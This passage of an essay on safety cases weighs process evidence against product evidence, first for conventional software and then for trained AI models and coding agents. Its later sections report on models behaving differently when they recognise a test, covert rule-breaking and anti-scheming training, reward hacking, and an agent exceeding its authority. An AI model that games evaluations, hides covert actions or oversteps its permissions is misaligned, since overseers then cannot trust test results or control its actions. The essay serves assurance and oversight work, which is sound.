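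Wassyng and colleagues object that a process gives only a statistical guarantee over all the products made with it. They liken relying on it to a murder trial with only circumstantial evidence. They are right that a figure such as 1% comes from a class of projects, but an assessor with no better information about a product should still take account of how similar ones turned out. The objection is a good reason, though, to look for information about the product itself.

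They also admit that product tests have limits. Canada banned all baby walkers because it decided that even well-made ones might not be safe. Software engineers turned to process partly because they had no agreed measurements of a program's dependability, and Wassyng and colleagues had not solved that problem either.

In *5 criteria for credibility*, slides for a meeting on software certification, Daniel Jackson of MIT (2013) called process arguments "arguments by 'delegation'" with minimal credibility. He thought consumers may reasonably rely on them but producers should not. A producer who cites IEC 61508 is asking the reader to trust that the standard's committee chose effective methods and that the team applied them well, when the producer could have shown what the software does.

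This is a strong objection to a certificate attached to the top of a safety case. Habli and Kelly would agree with it, since they attach process arguments to particular items of evidence. But one of Jackson's own examples, the statement that a component "was tested with full branch coverage", is about a particular test. Jackson's objection applies if the developer offers that statement in place of the test results, but the reader delegates much less if the results are included and the statement helps to show how much they cover.

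Some delegation remains even then, because the reader still has to trust the testers. An assessor can sometimes avoid this by repeating the work, since the original tester's qualifications matter much less once the assessor has repeated a test successfully. Wassyng and colleagues want assessors to have tools for rerunning the developer's tests and checking its proofs. They would have the certifier judge an agreed set of documents produced by the developer, without considering the quality of the process the team actually followed.

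Direct inspection works less well for checking the search for hazards. An assessor can inspect every hazard on the list, but not one that is missing from it. The assessor can repeat the search, but the result then depends on the assessor's own competence and method. Directed process evidence is therefore hardest to replace when judging whether the search was adequate, and the 737 MAX shows how much can depend on it.

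Jackson accepts that process is necessary. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* he recalls that officials certified an electronic voting system in 2003, but a different version then went into the voting booths. He argues that without a credible process, a certifier has no reason to think the software in use is the software that passed. He concludes that certification based entirely on the product makes no more sense than certification based entirely on process.

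### The risk in writing a case from scratch

A tailored argument can also go badly wrong. Rushby cites the independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. The developer of a safety case chooses the claims, the evidence and the reasoning connecting them, and may choose whatever supports a conclusion already reached. Strigini (2014) listed confirmation bias and ad hoc construction among the doubts about safety cases. A standard at least contains requirements that the developer did not choose. Rushby describes it as a floor based on many people's experience, whereas the team writing a single safety case may have much less support.

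That experience is easy to lose because standards seldom explain it. The branch-testing rule at Level A seems to exist to make testing thorough, but Rushby points out that it has two other effects. Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements, so they can satisfy the rule only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. The rule also exposes code that no requirement calls for and that might run unexpectedly. A developer who replaced the rule with another thorough form of testing could write a convincing argument and lose both protections without noticing.

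In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) criticised engineers who consider compliance with standards sufficient even though the standards disagree with one another. He also criticised those who write an assurance case, a structured argument like a safety case, but ignore the knowledge in the standards. He thought it sensible to combine compliance with an assurance case.

Habli and colleagues had described how much of the evidence from following DO-178B, such as records that trace requirements to tests, can support claims in a safety case, provided the claims concern the specific safety requirements. The argument may also show that the developer needs evidence the standard does not require, such as an analysis of how the design could fail. Rushby wanted the standards to state the purpose of each objective and the argument connecting it to safety. Until they do, an assessor can ask a developer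 who leaves out an objective to list everything the objective protected against and show what now provides that protection.

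## Applying the method to AI: claims about training and tests of the model

Habli and Kelly's 2007 chapter and the 2010 article with Hawkins concern conventional software, in which programmers write the rules that the program follows. Developers of a trained model instead choose the data and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. York researchers have developed safety cases for machine learning, mainly for components such as pedestrian detectors. Extending their method to the language models that companies now run as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is an inference from that work, as is the coding agent example below.

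Process evidence for a trained model consists of records of its data, its training and how people oversaw both. Product evidence consists of evaluations, which test what the model does, and analyses of its internals. Some items can be either kind. For example, a check that a set of driving images includes enough night scenes is product evidence for a claim about the images, but process evidence for a claim about the detector trained on them. This fits Habli and Kelly's view that evidence is direct only relative to a claim.

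### The York work on machine learning

Kelly had written about neural networks in 2003, before the paper on certification arguments. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed four criteria for a network in a safety-critical role:

- It correctly performs the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it is learning.
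- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

All four are claims about the product, though Kurd and Kelly expected process and product arguments to be "closely coupled" for neural networks. They did not think checking the network's outputs for chosen inputs would be enough to support the first criterion. Engineers would also need to see what the parts of the network do, but a typical network spreads its functions across its weights in a way nobody can read. Kurd and Kelly suggested building networks from modules with understandable functions, and letting a network learn during development but not in use. They acknowledged that these constraints could reduce performance.

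A York team that included Habli later published a full method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages, each with a claim, evidence for it and a reusable argument in GSN. It is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release.

| Stage | Main claim | Evidence or context |
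|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | Descriptions of the system and its environment |
| Requirements | The model's own safety requirements preserve the intent of the system's | Expert review, simulation |
| Data | The data for development and testing are sufficient | Checks of the data, a log of how the team produced them |
| Learning | The team developed the model appropriately | Internal test results, a log of design decisions |
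| Verification | The model meets each safety requirement | Tests or proofs, a log showing independence from the developers |
| Deployment | The model still meets the requirements inside the full system | Integration tests, a log of erroneous behaviour |

The first two stages resemble the work on the metal press. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into requirements they can measure on the model. The model might have to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and across a defined range of lighting.

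The team then has to specify which images it needs and justify any gaps. Some gaps are almost inevitable because there are so many combinations to cover. For a model that classifies road signs, combining 43 classes of sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction already gives 16,856.

AMLAS gives product and process evidence the same roles that Habli and Kelly do. Verification results support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements. AMLAS attaches arguments about the data and the training to that claim at marked points, to give an assessor more confidence in it. It places the claim that the verifiers worked independently alongside the test results.

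The method requires a lot of work from developers, even for a narrow component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The full process produces 34 items of evidence. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues also covered general-purpose models in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025).

### What the training record leaves open

According to Hawkins and colleagues, good data make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements, but data alone cannot guarantee it. In one of their examples, a team's development process yields five models that sort objects into ten classes. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for every class, but each does better on a different class. An assessor could tell which model was safest on a country road by testing all five, but not by reading only the record of that process.

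In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

A test score also depends on how people made the test. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model for eye disease, in which three retinal specialists supplied the correct answers. The model's errors fell by 30% when the specialists settled their disagreements together instead of taking a majority vote. An assessor who saw only the two scores might think the developers had improved the model.

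Training and test data can share a gap, too. DeepMind trained a model for detecting acute kidney failure on records, 93.6% of which came from men. If the test records came from the same source, a high overall score would give an assessor little reason to trust the model's results for women.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when someone is testing it, unlike a metal press, which behaves the same way whether a tester or an operator jams its controls. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This matters beyond the laboratory because, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that depend partly on evaluations.

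In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained against one type of covert behaviour and then ran 26 evaluations. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. The Decoder reported that covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them.

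The remarks probably cannot explain the whole improvement. In o3 they rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. If both rates cover the same runs, more than ten points of the fall remain unexplained, even assuming that every additional remark prevented a covert action. The scores alone cannot show whether those points reflect a real change in behaviour or awareness that never appeared in the written reasoning.

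The problem persists in newer models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, observed that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed fixed tests as only one of its methods. OpenAI also monitors models in training and in use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledged that each method has limits.

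### Which evidence should bear the claim

Evaluation awareness is a good reason to give more weight to training evidence. Apollo Research comes close to making this case, although it studies both training and test evidence. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to examine whether training at OpenAI gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reward-based training continues. A reviewer who knows what the training rewarded can look for this fault before any evaluation reveals it. Training also affects what a model does in situations that nobody thought to test.

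The case for relying on evaluation is that nobody can yet infer a model's behaviour from its training record. As OpenAI put it, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Hawkins and colleagues similarly require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement. A developer who changes the training to make a model more honest still has to test whether the change worked.

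The case for evaluation is stronger when the claim is about the model's behaviour. A training record can give reasons to suspect a fault, but it cannot show that the fault is absent. It is most useful for deciding what to test and how far to trust a test that finds no fault, which is close to the role Habli and Kelly gave process evidence.

Kelly and Habli's method needs one addition for language models. Trust in the press's test results depended on the testers and their tools, but trust in a language model's results also depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as when it doesn't. A claim that it does needs its own product evidence.

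### A claim that an agent stays within its authorised tasks

Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding agent stays within its authorised tasks when it works on customers' software. Evaluators give the agent 3,000 tasks, each with an easy way to exceed its authority, such as a password left in a file. The agent stays within its authority on all of them. The company can then claim with 95% confidence, using the formula for failure-free testing, that the agent oversteps on no more than about one such task in a thousand. If customers gave it a million comparable tasks a day, the result would still be consistent with about a thousand violations daily.

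Even this figure depends on several other claims. Following Habli and Kelly, the developer would attach them to the evaluation result as away goals.

One claim is that the evaluators tested the version that customers use. An agent's version includes its weights, instructions, tools and permissions. The developer can keep a digital fingerprint of the weights and a copy of the settings, and compare both with the released product. Further training can invalidate the test result, even if that training has nothing to do with safety. In the 2025 study, training aimed only at performance eroded the alignment of a model that had already been trained for safety, according to The Decoder.

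The developer must also show that the model did not train on the test tasks. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers can always find a model that handles a particular failed example without fixing the wider fault. Verifiers should therefore hide their data from the developers and record how they did so. For a language model, the developer could also search the training data for copies of the tasks, or have evaluators write new tasks after training ends.

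A safety case also needs evidence that the evaluators were independent and had enough access. In AMLAS, the more critical the model is, the more independent they must be, which may require a separate team or organisation. Being able to send the agent prompts is not enough access, because evaluators who cannot see its reasoning, its settings or the training data have to take the developer's word on most of the claims above. The safety case should list what the evaluators could see and what access the developer refused.

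The developer then has to argue that the agent behaved in the tests as it would in ordinary work. Records of the testers' qualifications cannot establish this. Evaluators can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about testing, rerun tasks with those remarks removed, and compare the test results with the agent's behavior in monitored real use.

This claim can change the figure a great deal. If the agent recognised nine in ten tests and behaved better because of it, only 300 of the 3,000 trials would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the figure would weaken from one violation in a thousand tasks to one in a hundred. If it did so in every test, the trials would support no figure.

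Another 3,000 similar tasks would not help much with that doubt. An analysis of the agent's internals might, because it is conceptually independent of behavioural tests. Both could still rely on the same mistake, such as a poor definition of "authorised".

### Where an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fits

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and improves its procedures. A certificate under this standard has the same weakness as the ISO 9001 certificate in the faulty argument that Habli and Kelly drew. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't identify the version of the coding agent or the tasks that evaluators gave the agent.

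As with ISO 9001, the auditors' findings on version control could still help to show that the tested agent is the released one, if they cover this model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001, which gives an assessor even less to rely on than a certificate would.

### What AI developers do now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company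 had introduced safety cases. The company also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A safety case for a training run has to come before the finished model exists, so the developer can't test that model yet but can test earlier versions and the barriers around the run. OpenAI relies on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to contain models during research. Tests of a sandbox are product evidence about the whole system. Like the second interlock in the missile, the sandbox can lower the risk even if the model misbehaves, provided the model cannot defeat it.

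In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories.

Evaluators with this kind of access can see both process and product evidence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models being trained and follow the decisions behind them. But Anthropic noted that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no settled way to fund them, which matters for their independence.

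In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting how a task is graded). Such work could supply the kind of process argument that Habli and Kelly wanted. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

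Outside evaluators can also review a developer's whole argument. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

The public may see much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves. A safety case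 that uses the conclusions therefore needs an argument that METR was competent and independent and had enough access. Jackson's complaint about delegation applies here too, although readers are relying on an outside evaluator instead of the developer.
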